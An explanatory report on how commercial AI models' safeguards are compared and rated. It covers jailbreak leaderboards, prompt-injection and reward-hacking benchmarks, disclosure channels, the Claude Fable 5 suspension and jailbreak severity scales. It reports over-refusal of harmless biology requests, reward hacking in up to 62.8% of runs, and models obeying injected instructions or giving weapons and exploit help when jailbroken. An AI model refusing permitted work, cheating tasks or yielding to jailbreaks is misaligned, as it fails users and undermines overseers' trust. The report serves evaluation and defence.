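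Over-refusals disrupt research. Three models refused more than half of the harmless prompts, and in an automated research process, one refusal can stop all the later steps. Refusals depended on the task as well as the target. Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict the structure of a harmless human protein, but 84% of requests to design an enzyme. Models that refuse often can still miss real threats. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports tests of 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The models refused a significant share of routine tasks, yet failed to recognise many disguised threats. The company attributes some of the needless refusals to safeguards that react to a request's surface wording.

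### When variation is proper

Some differences between vendors are reasonable. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes two approaches to dangerous biological knowledge. Some developers refuse whenever they are in doubt, which can hinder doctors, students and researchers. Others refuse very little and risk helping someone dangerous. A vendor that sells mainly to vetted laboratories could reasonably be more permissive than one whose chatbot is open to anyone, and customers benefit from having that choice.

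Customers may also want to set the level of caution themselves. Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on five models, using 36 of their test prompts. Amazon Nova Pro refused nothing under three of the system prompts, but refused 86.7% of the time when the fourth told it to refuse if in doubt. Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate stayed between 94% and 100% throughout. Nova was less consistent than Claude but gave the customer more control, which a school might value as long as it knows that Nova will refuse very little without the right instruction.

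Context can change what a request means. If a user asks how a lock works and later says the lock is on a neighbour's door, the model should become more cautious. A tester who counts this as inconsistency would penalise good judgement. Similarly, a new version that answers harmless questions its predecessor refused is an improvement, even though the two versions are inconsistent with each other.

This defence is weaker for the 15 prompts with an openly harmful aim. Refusal rates on them ranged from 1.3% to 100%, and it is hard to think of a legitimate policy that would explain the lowest figure. Policy and context also can't justify different decisions on identical runs. Such inconsistency wastes honest users' time when the request is harmless, and it means an attacker who is refused can ask again and may get an answer.

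## What have comparisons of commercial models found?

An attacker who gets a refusal can ask the same model again or try another vendor's model, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that public safety depends heavily on the weakest leading model attackers can access. Four organisations have published large comparisons of how well different vendors' models resist attacks. They found wide gaps between models, but each measured something different, so a model can rank high in one comparison and low in another.

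### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, launched its leaderboard in July 2026. The group attacked four companies' flagship models through their APIs: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The technical report by Timm and colleagues lists no funder in its acknowledgements, only two companies that helped experts review the test requests.

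Timm and colleagues gathered 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can combine into more than 100 million attacks, so the team tried a sample of 1,500 on every model. The team generated 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. All the attacks were static, so although some included a follow-up message, its text didn't depend on the model's answer.

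The team paired the attacks with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests state a harmful aim openly, and the other half leave the aim unstated but ask for technical details that have little legitimate use. Outside experts reviewed the second half and agreed less about the requests on chemistry and explosives, which overlap more with legitimate work. The team tested each attack that passed two rounds of screening in a domain on all 72 of that domain's requests, and counted it as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 (75%).

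| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert's attacks worked best in the same domains as the random attacks, so the expert seems to have exploited existing weak points more effectively without revealing new kinds. The expert wrote one set of attacks for all the models, and Timm and colleagues expect attacks tailored to a single model to do even better.

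The dollar amounts depend on how they are calculated. The median of $164 for Grok 4.5 mentioned earlier is another estimate from the same report. According to Timm and colleagues, the alternative methods change the costs but not the order of the models.

FAR.AI's launch post makes a broader claim than the technical report, describing the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as drawing out harmful information "across every domain we tested". In the technical report, $58 is the cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and none of the expert's 500 attacks on that model was universal for biology. Grok's cyber safeguards were the cheapest to break, at $24.

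Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may still have given some harmful answers despite their zeros, because a jailbreak that worked on half of the requests in a domain would not have counted as universal. All four models did a lot of reasoning before they answered in the final tests, which Timm and colleagues say generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. A customer who turns reasoning down to save money may therefore get weaker safeguards than the table suggests.

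Timm and colleagues had tested some older models two weeks earlier. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, so the strong results were not limited to the newest releases. Grok had improved only in biology, where the expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. The newer version had a similar or larger number in each of the other four domains.

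The leaderboard leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but FAR.AI tested one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, separately in May. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past the model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. One public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. The test used a different method, so its success rates can't be used to rank DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the leaderboard, but Grok 4.5 may not be the easiest commercial model to break.

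### A floor for safeguards

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with its leaderboard. The standard requires developers to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that stop any known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks from reliably getting usable help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass casualty. It requires only defences that other developers have already described publicly and used in their products.

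This makes the standard a minimum. If a model fails, an attacker can break it with common techniques that other vendors already block, and its developer can't easily argue that the problem is unsolved. A model that passes has resisted one family of static attacks, but the standard doesn't cover adaptive attacks, agents that act on their own, or harms outside the five domains.

Even within that family, a test can cover only a small part of the possible attacks. If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, then by the rule of three, up to about one in 333 attacks in the whole pool could still be. A pool of more than 100 million could therefore contain 300,000 universal ones or more, or none.

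FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. It would suit that purpose because a minimum standard is useful for excluding products. A buyer could use the July results to question Google and SpaceXAI about their safeguards, but not to choose between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard also doesn't measure how much a jailbroken model could help an attacker. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct, so a model that fails the standard may be less dangerous than a more capable one that passes.

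Publishing the standard lets developers see which 67 techniques to block. Blocking them makes products safer against common attacks, but it also makes the test less informative about attacks it leaves out. FAR.AI plans to revise the list as attacks and defences change.

### Gray Swan's tracker and competitions

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. The tracker brings together 17 benchmarks and the firm's public red-teaming competitions. Its figures cover several different sets of models, which are easy to confuse:

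| Number of models | What the number covers |
|---|---|
| 147 | All 19 public competitions since September 2024 |
| 78 | Model releases that have their own report |
| 54 | The benchmarks on chemical and biological misuse |
| 26 | Models attacked in the November 2026 competition |
| 24 | Models in the published ranking from that competition |
| 20 | The benchmark on cheating at ordinary tasks |

The two misuse benchmarks test whether models will help with chemical or biological weapons, using both single messages and conversations. Each measures the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards. Among the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra failed on 1.4% of attempts for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. The figures were 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The tracker also found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, according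 to iAfrica's summary of a TechCrunch report.

In the November competition, called Hazard Hunt, people attacked models whose names were hidden. Attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3% of messages, and most often against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%. Each model would have received about 220,000 messages if participants spread them evenly, so chance can't explain this gap. Smaller gaps are less certain, because someone who found an attack that worked on one model might have kept using it there, which would raise that model's rate.

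Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark measures how often an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. iAfrica reports the lowest rates for two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%), with Anthropic's models close behind. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL again did worst, at 94.3%. Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë* also gives a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

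These percentages give the chance of at least one success within 15 attacks, while the misuse benchmarks allow one attempt. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, 94.3% within 15 attacks would mean about 17% for each attack, and 2.3% would mean about 0.15%. Argon's 2.3% rate for prompt injection is therefore not equivalent to GPT-6.2 Sol's 2.3% rate for requests about chemical weapons. Even the converted rates are not directly comparable, because the two benchmarks measure different weaknesses.

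### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes comparisons of AI models, launched a safety index on the same day as Gray Swan's tracker. Most jailbreak rankings cover only harmful requests, but this index also rewards a model for answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes five evaluations, four of them adapted from public benchmarks, including FORTRESS. The company built the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques.

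The score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers. Refusals of harmful requests get more weight because the harms are severe, and the choice of weight can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. In a weighted average where refusals count double, A scores 88.7 and B scores 91.7. If refusals count four times as much, A scores 92.4 and B scores 91.0. A ranks higher once refusals count slightly more than three times as much as answers to harmless requests.

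No single weight suits every customer. A company that offers a chatbot to anonymous users might prefer A, but a laboratory whose staff ask legitimate questions about toxins might find it unusable. The laboratory should look at each rate separately before relying on the combined score.

Artificial Analysis also developed a risk taxonomy with Nvidia and Microsoft, with support from more than 20 other organisations. The taxonomy has five broad areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. The index covers only a small part of the taxonomy, mainly offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety and weapons of mass destruction. Artificial Analysis chose harms that almost everyone condemns, which avoids many disputes about what a model should refuse. It left out harms where the right answer is a matter of judgement, such as bias and manipulation, or depends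 heavily on context, such as privacy. A bank worried about leaks of customer data would learn little from the index, because data protection is only planned for future versions.

The index tests open-weight and proprietary models differently. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developer's own service, which may include filters outside the model. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers. The company reasons that a motivated attacker would use the models this way, since anyone who downloads a model can leave out the filters. This is a sensible test of what an attacker can do with each model, but a worse test of what a customer gets from a hosted open-weight model, because the host may have added its own filters.

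The test may also make open-weight models look safer than they are. Timm and colleagues note that an attacker who runs one can interfere directly with how it generates its answer. A determined attacker could therefore do more than remove the filters.

### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared benchmarks, has a draft jailbreak benchmark (v0.5) that tests each model with and without jailbreak attacks. It measures the percentage of acceptable responses to ordinary prompts, some of which ask for harmful help, and then the percentage under attack. The difference is the model's "resilience gap". If a model gives acceptable responses 80% of the time in ordinary use and 60% under attack, its gap is 20 percentage points.

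MLCommons tested 39 text models with 1,200 prompts in 12 categories of harm. The average score fell by 19.81% under attack, and by 25.27% for five models that accept images as well as text. According to the benchmark's main page, all 39 text models scored lower under attack than in ordinary use, but according to the FAQ, only 35 got a lower grade. Each grade presumably covers a range of scores, so the other four could score lower and keep the same grade.

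The gap between a model's scores on an ordinary safety test and under attack shows how much the ordinary test can overstate the model's resistance. The gap is a poor way to rank models, so a buyer also needs the score under attack. For example, a model that falls from 98% to 88% has a gap of 10 points, while one that falls from 70% to 65% has a gap of only 5 points but gives many more harmful responses both before and during the attacks.

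The benchmark's automatic judge also makes many mistakes. MLCommons gives it a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7%, and warns that such errors make it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions. If these are the shares of harmful and harmless responses that the judge gets wrong, and they are the same with and without attacks, a true gap of about 37 points would be measured as 20. But the judge may make more mistakes on responses to jailbreaks, which can have unusual formats. For example, if it wrongly flagged 5% of a model's ordinary responses and 25% of its responses to jailbreaks, the model would have a measured gap of 20 points even if it never gave harmful help. MLCommons uses the same judge for both tests, but that doesn't remove this problem.

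The draft covers only single messages in English. MLCommons published the results without the models' names, which it planned to add in version 1.0. The draft supports the general finding that jailbreaks weaken nearly every model's safeguards, but it can't help a customer choose a vendor.

### Do the rankings agree?

Few named models appear in more than one of the four comparisons, partly because vendors replace them quickly. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 in July, and by December Gray Swan was publishing results for Grok 4.7. The table below therefore includes results from RefusalBench, the biology comparison in the previous section, and one model that did badly in two of Gray Swan's tests.

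| Model | One result | Another result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Timm and colleagues: no universal jailbreaks | RefusalBench: refused 57% of harmless biology prompts |
| GPT-5.5 | Timm and colleagues: no universal jailbreaks | RefusalBench: refused 58% of harmless biology prompts |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Timm and colleagues: 18 universal jailbreaks among random attacks, 231 among expert ones | RefusalBench: refused 4% of harmless biology prompts |
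| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan: easiest of 24 models to break in November | iAfrica: most vulnerable to prompt injection |

The comparisons agree fairly well on which companies' models best resist misuse. FAR.AI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were much harder to jailbreak than those from Google and SpaceXAI. An earlier Cisco comparison by Conley and Chang found a similar divide among older models. In December, both GPT-6.2 models did better than Gemini 4 Neon on Gray Swan's misuse benchmarks. These teams used different attacks on different versions, so OpenAI's lead over Google probably reflects a real difference in safeguards, though any new release could change the order.

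The ranking changes with the kind of harm tested. Google's newest models did best against prompt injection, ahead of Anthropic's. Gray Swan also measures reward hacking, or cheating to get a good score without properly completing a task. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places in that test, according to iAfrica. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Neither test measures whether a model refuses a harmful request from its user, so customers should choose the ranking that matches their product. For an assistant that reads strangers' emails, prompt injection may matter more than resistance to questions about weapons.

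Different attacks can also produce results that seem to conflict. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same month, Cisco researchers reported that no major chatbot they tested fully resisted questions about biological weapons (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). They got past safeguards within five turns of conversation. Both findings can be true of the same model, because FAR.AI required one fixed attack to work on three quarters of a domain's requests, which is much harder than getting one dangerous answer.

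GAO investigators got attack plans from all four chatbots they tested. These were consumer products available in spring 2026: Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*. The investigators worked on each product for up to 12 hours and could change their approach after a refusal. FAR.AI sent static attacks to newer models through the API, so its results don't contradict GAO's and can't show that the newer models would have resisted GAO's investigators.

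GAO's results can't be used to rank the four vendors either, because GAO asked two chatbots to plan a bombing and the other two to plan an attack on the electricity grid. GAO also concealed which chatbot produced each plan.

The largest disagreement over the models in the table comes from how the tests are scored. All 360 of FAR.AI's test requests are harmful, so models are not penalized for over-refusal. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, but each refused more than half of the harmless biology prompts in RefusalBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused hardly any of those prompts, but hundreds of FAR.AI's attacks were universal on it. A security team and a biology department could therefore reasonably prefer different models.

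RefusalBench also shows that how often a model refuses plain requests is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of the benchmark's openly harmful prompts when they were sent without a jailbreak, but its safeguards were still easy to get around.

### Objections to the rankings

Public test requests can end up in a model's training data. A model trained to refuse those exact requests scores better even if it still fails on similar ones. The Artificial Analysis index is exposed to this problem because four of its five evaluations come from public benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private to prevent this, and MLCommons keeps the text of its attacks secret. FAR.AI took its techniques from public sources but wrote new versions of them, because vendors often patch the exact prompts that circulate online.

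Keeping a test private doesn't completely solve the problem, because testers who use a vendor's API send their requests to that vendor, which may record them. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tests models for developers, forbids firms by contract to train on its evaluations. It reports only overall results, so that developers can't work on individual questions, and adds canary strings, unique pieces of text that help to reveal whether a test has leaked.

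Secrecy also makes errors harder for outsiders to find. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a set of supposedly harmful prompts and found many harmless ones, but only because they had access to the prompts. FAR.AI offers a full version of its report on request to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. This seems better than total secrecy, because outsiders can check the test without working attacks being made public.

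Commercial ties are a more serious concern for Gray Swan than for FAR.AI. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance among the companies that use Gray Swan's services. It also reports that Zico Kolter, the firm's co-founder and chief scientist, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan's sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers private red teaming and comparisons with rival models. The firm also sells Cygnal, software that blocks harmful requests and answers, so poor public results for unprotected models could help its sales.

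Gray Swan replies that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Its competitions, however, have had outside money. In October 2026, the firm announced in its *Latest News* a $300,000 challenge whose prize pool it was offering jointly with leading AI laboratories. The two statements are compatible if the firm doesn't count competitions among the evaluations it pays for, but a reader who sees both kinds of result on one tracker could easily miss the distinction.

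*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, sets a stricter standard. It says that organisations embedded in AI companies to evaluate them should have no other significant commercial business with those companies, keep full editorial control, and accept no payment that depends on what they find. These conditions are also a useful test of independence for public leaderboards, although the letter doesn't cover them. Gray Swan would meet the condition on editorial control but probably not the one on commercial business, because it does paid work for the laboratories.

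The published results give some reassurance that Gray Swan's ties to AI companies have not biased its rankings. An Nvidia model came last in both the November competition and the prompt-injection test, even though Gray Swan is developing 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia. FAR.AI, using its own attacks, also ranked an OpenAI model among the two strongest, which supports the good results for OpenAI's models that Kolter's position might call into question. Subtler influence is harder to rule out. A laboratory that buys private tests from Gray Swan may get practice against the kinds of attack that later appear in public ones, and a rival without a contract would not.

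Artificial Analysis has a different kind of tie, because its partners helped to identify which harms the index should cover first. Some of them, including Nvidia and Microsoft, develop models, and others, such as Scale AI, Gray Swan and Cisco, sell testing or security products. The chosen harms are hard to dispute, but partners with an interest in the results may also influence which harms are added next. The remaining areas include deception, training-data disclosure and bias, where vendors may have more to lose.

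Another objection is that these rankings reward refusal too much. Anthropic argued in a paper on 13 November 2026 that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The company wants tests that follow a model's behaviour throughout a conversation. Anthropic has an interest in how evaluators count refusals, because its own models have refused many harmless requests in some tests. However, Conley and Chang's results for conversations support its argument.

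Artificial Analysis answers part of this objection by including harmless requests in its score, and it plans to add more sophisticated attacks. FAR.AI and MLCommons don't reward models for answering harmless requests. FAR.AI could fix this fairly easily by sending harmless requests from the same five domains to the same APIs and publishing the refusal rate beside the cost of a jailbreak. Customers could then see whether Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted its attacks by recognising harm or by refusing too much.

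## How are findings rated for severity and reported to vendors?

A vendor can learn from a leaderboard that its safeguards are weak, but to repair them it needs to see the individual jailbreaks. Testing before release doesn't find them all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, which none of FAR.AI's 1,500 static attacks had done. Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They argue that people who find such jailbreaks often have nowhere safe to report them.

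### From discovery to publication

Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak that gets a model to write working attack code in 6 of 20 tries. The tester should first report it privately, because criminals could use a public post before the vendor has blocked the technique. A useful report includes the model version, the settings, and the full conversations from both failed and successful tries. The vendor needs the failures to estimate how often the jailbreak works, and so how many tries it may take to reproduce the result. At a success rate of 30%, five new tries will all fail about 17% of the time, so a vendor that gives up after five could dismiss a real finding.

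Next, the vendor rates how severe the jailbreak is to help decide how quickly to act. If the jailbreak also works on other companies' models, someone has to warn those companies. Finally, the tester publishes an account, usually without the dangerous details.

Software security has followed roughly this sequence for decades, under the name coordinated disclosure. The finder waits a few months before publishing so the vendor can prepare a fix, but can warn others who are affected in the meantime. The vendor can delay publication but can't prevent it indefinitely. Since 1988, the coordination centre CERT/CC has received reports of software flaws, brokered fixes among vendors and published advisories. With jailbreaks, how much of this sequence happens depends mostly on which channel the tester uses.

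### The channels and their terms

| Channel | Who can report | What the tester may publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse | Researchers whom the company accepts | Nothing without the company's consent |
| Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | The finding, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
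| Contracted testing | Firms that the vendor hires | Whatever the contract allows |
| Government institutes | Government testers, with the vendor's cooperation | Whatever the institute releases |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its six member companies | Nothing by default, as the channel is private |
| Feedback buttons and general email addresses | Anyone | No agreed terms |

The two weapons bounties require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and communication, and Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Participants can't see the rubric used to grade their work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that neither agreement clearly lets a researcher warn a second vendor whose model has the same weakness.

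Anthropic launched a cyber programme on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne after the Fable 5 suspension. The programme has no NDA and explicitly lets researchers share their findings with other vendors. It doesn't pay researchers, although Anthropic has written that a lack of well-paid channels might tempt people to sell jailbreaks on the black market.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's alternatives, a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints, but found nowhere to describe a jailbreak method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (known as xAI at the time) about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on the report without telling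 him, but a researcher who hears nothing can't know whether it is safe to publish.

Contracted testers at least know whom to contact. Even so, in Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, the laboratories listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act.

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by AI companies, passes findings between vendors. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), its director's testimony to Congress in June 2026, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. All six have joined a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Meserole also said that companies need clearer guidance on what they can share under antitrust and export control law. SpaceXAI is not on his list, so it would have to learn some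 other way about a jailbreak that also works on Grok.

### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026, a jailbreak report reached the US government before the vendor and the finder had agreed on how serious it was, and the result was a commercial model going offline worldwide. The main dates are as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and, to a small group, Claude Mythos 5 |
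| Thursday 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells US officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| Friday 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic takes both models offline |
| Friday 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| Tuesday 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| Wednesday 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |

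Amazon's researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, in which it has invested at least $13 billion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak on a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other laboratories.

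It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Fortune, 2026). At least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and wouldn't explain the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios attributed the letter to the White House, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic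 Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

The order barred foreign nationals from access without government approval, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. Fable 5 stayed offline for almost three weeks. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed the powers it relied on for publicly accessible AI systems.

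### The dispute over severity

Anthropic called the finding a narrow jailbreak that had exposed minor, previously known flaws. It later repeated Amazon's tests on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, also found the flaws Amazon had reported, and that every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic argued that if a finding like this justified withdrawing a model, no developer could release a new one.

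Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, largely agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask and that the government's response seemed out of line with the report.

Officials maintained that the jailbreak had unlocked dangerous capabilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" by dismissing the finding as isolated when it could have fixed the problem or paused access. An administration official said that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they fell below the level of Mythos. Officials therefore seem to have been more concerned about what the underlying model could produce if the safeguards failed more badly, while Anthropic looked at what it had already produced.

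Anthropic's retests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. A jailbreak demonstrated on easy flaws might also work on difficult ones that only a Mythos-class model can find. To rule this out, testers would have to try the technique on difficult flaws, but the retests Anthropic described covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic did say that the technique had exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos. On the public evidence, the company has the better case about the severity of this finding, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic or a reviewer it chose. Anthropic also says the government had supplied only verbal evidence by the time of the order.

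The settlement did not resolve the disagreement. Anthropic trained a classifier to block a technique it still considered minor. It also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to notify it of significant jailbreaks. Anthropic says testers at CAISI agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a separate dispute from Fable 5's first week. A hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. In both cases, the company was judging a claim about its own product without an agreed standard that others could apply.

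### Anthropic's severity scale

At the start of July, Anthropic published a draft of such a standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, through which it gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models for defensive work. The scale covers only cyber jailbreaks and awards points on four axes:

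| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and prompting skill an attacker needs after learning the technique | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
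| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain is scored from 0 to 4. Unreliable output lowers the score, because an attacker who needs an expert to pick out the few correct answers has gained less. A jailbreak's scores on the second and third axes may also not match its score on the first. For example, it might need great skill with language models but produce something even an experienced hacker couldn't, or be easy to use but help only novices.

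The total points place a finding in one of five bands: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below, so a single critical finding may be worse for a vendor than ten low ones. One of its examples of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). An attack that anyone could learn from common tutorials gets CJS-0.

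If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, however public or easy the jailbreak is. This keeps vendors from treating every harmless trick as an emergency, but it also makes the first score decisive. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would probably score zero or close to it. Officials who considered it dangerous would have disputed that score, so the scale might have clarified the disagreement without resolving it.

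Raters may use their judgement to set the final rating above the total from the four axes, but never below it. They might raise it if the model revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, if nobody could fix the jailbreak soon, or if the jailbreak became more dangerous in combination with another open finding. This rule prevents a vendor from arguing for a rating below the total afterwards, but the vendor can still give low scores on the axes to begin with.

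On the discoverability axis, a technique that took months to find scores 0 if the finder reports it confidentially, but gets the maximum score if the finder posts it online. That makes sense as a forecast of misuse, but if a higher rating brings a faster fix, the scale gives impatient researchers a reason to publish.

### How a rating falls over time

Anthropic illustrates the capability axis with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a logging tool that a vast number of Java programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when no other tool or model could, Anthropic would rate the capability gain as substantial. If a present-day model found the same flaw, Anthropic would rate the gain as zero and lower the rating to CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

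A rating therefore needs a date, and a customer who reads an old one should ask what other tools can do now. The comparison also includes other vendors' models. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, the rating of a jailbreak on the first vendor's model falls, even if that vendor has fixed nothing. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much one jailbreak adds to total risk. But each vendor may then point to the others' models and conclude that its own jailbreaks matter little, while attackers can still get help from several models.

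### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. It is open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*. Kumari reports that the Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks while refining it.

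The four components closely match Anthropic's axes: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Each runs from 0 to 3. The Forum groups them into severity and likelihood, then combines the two into a final rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents "strikingly similar" and notes that Anthropic co-founded the Forum, but found no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the new one.

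The top scores differ somewhat. Anthropic gives full marks for capability gain when a jailbreak produces expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts. The Forum's version gives full marks when the jailbroken model can attack about as well as a model without safeguards. For scope, a jailbreak gets the top score if it works without redesign on at least two unrelated kinds of cyber task, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. It can get that score without meeting FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

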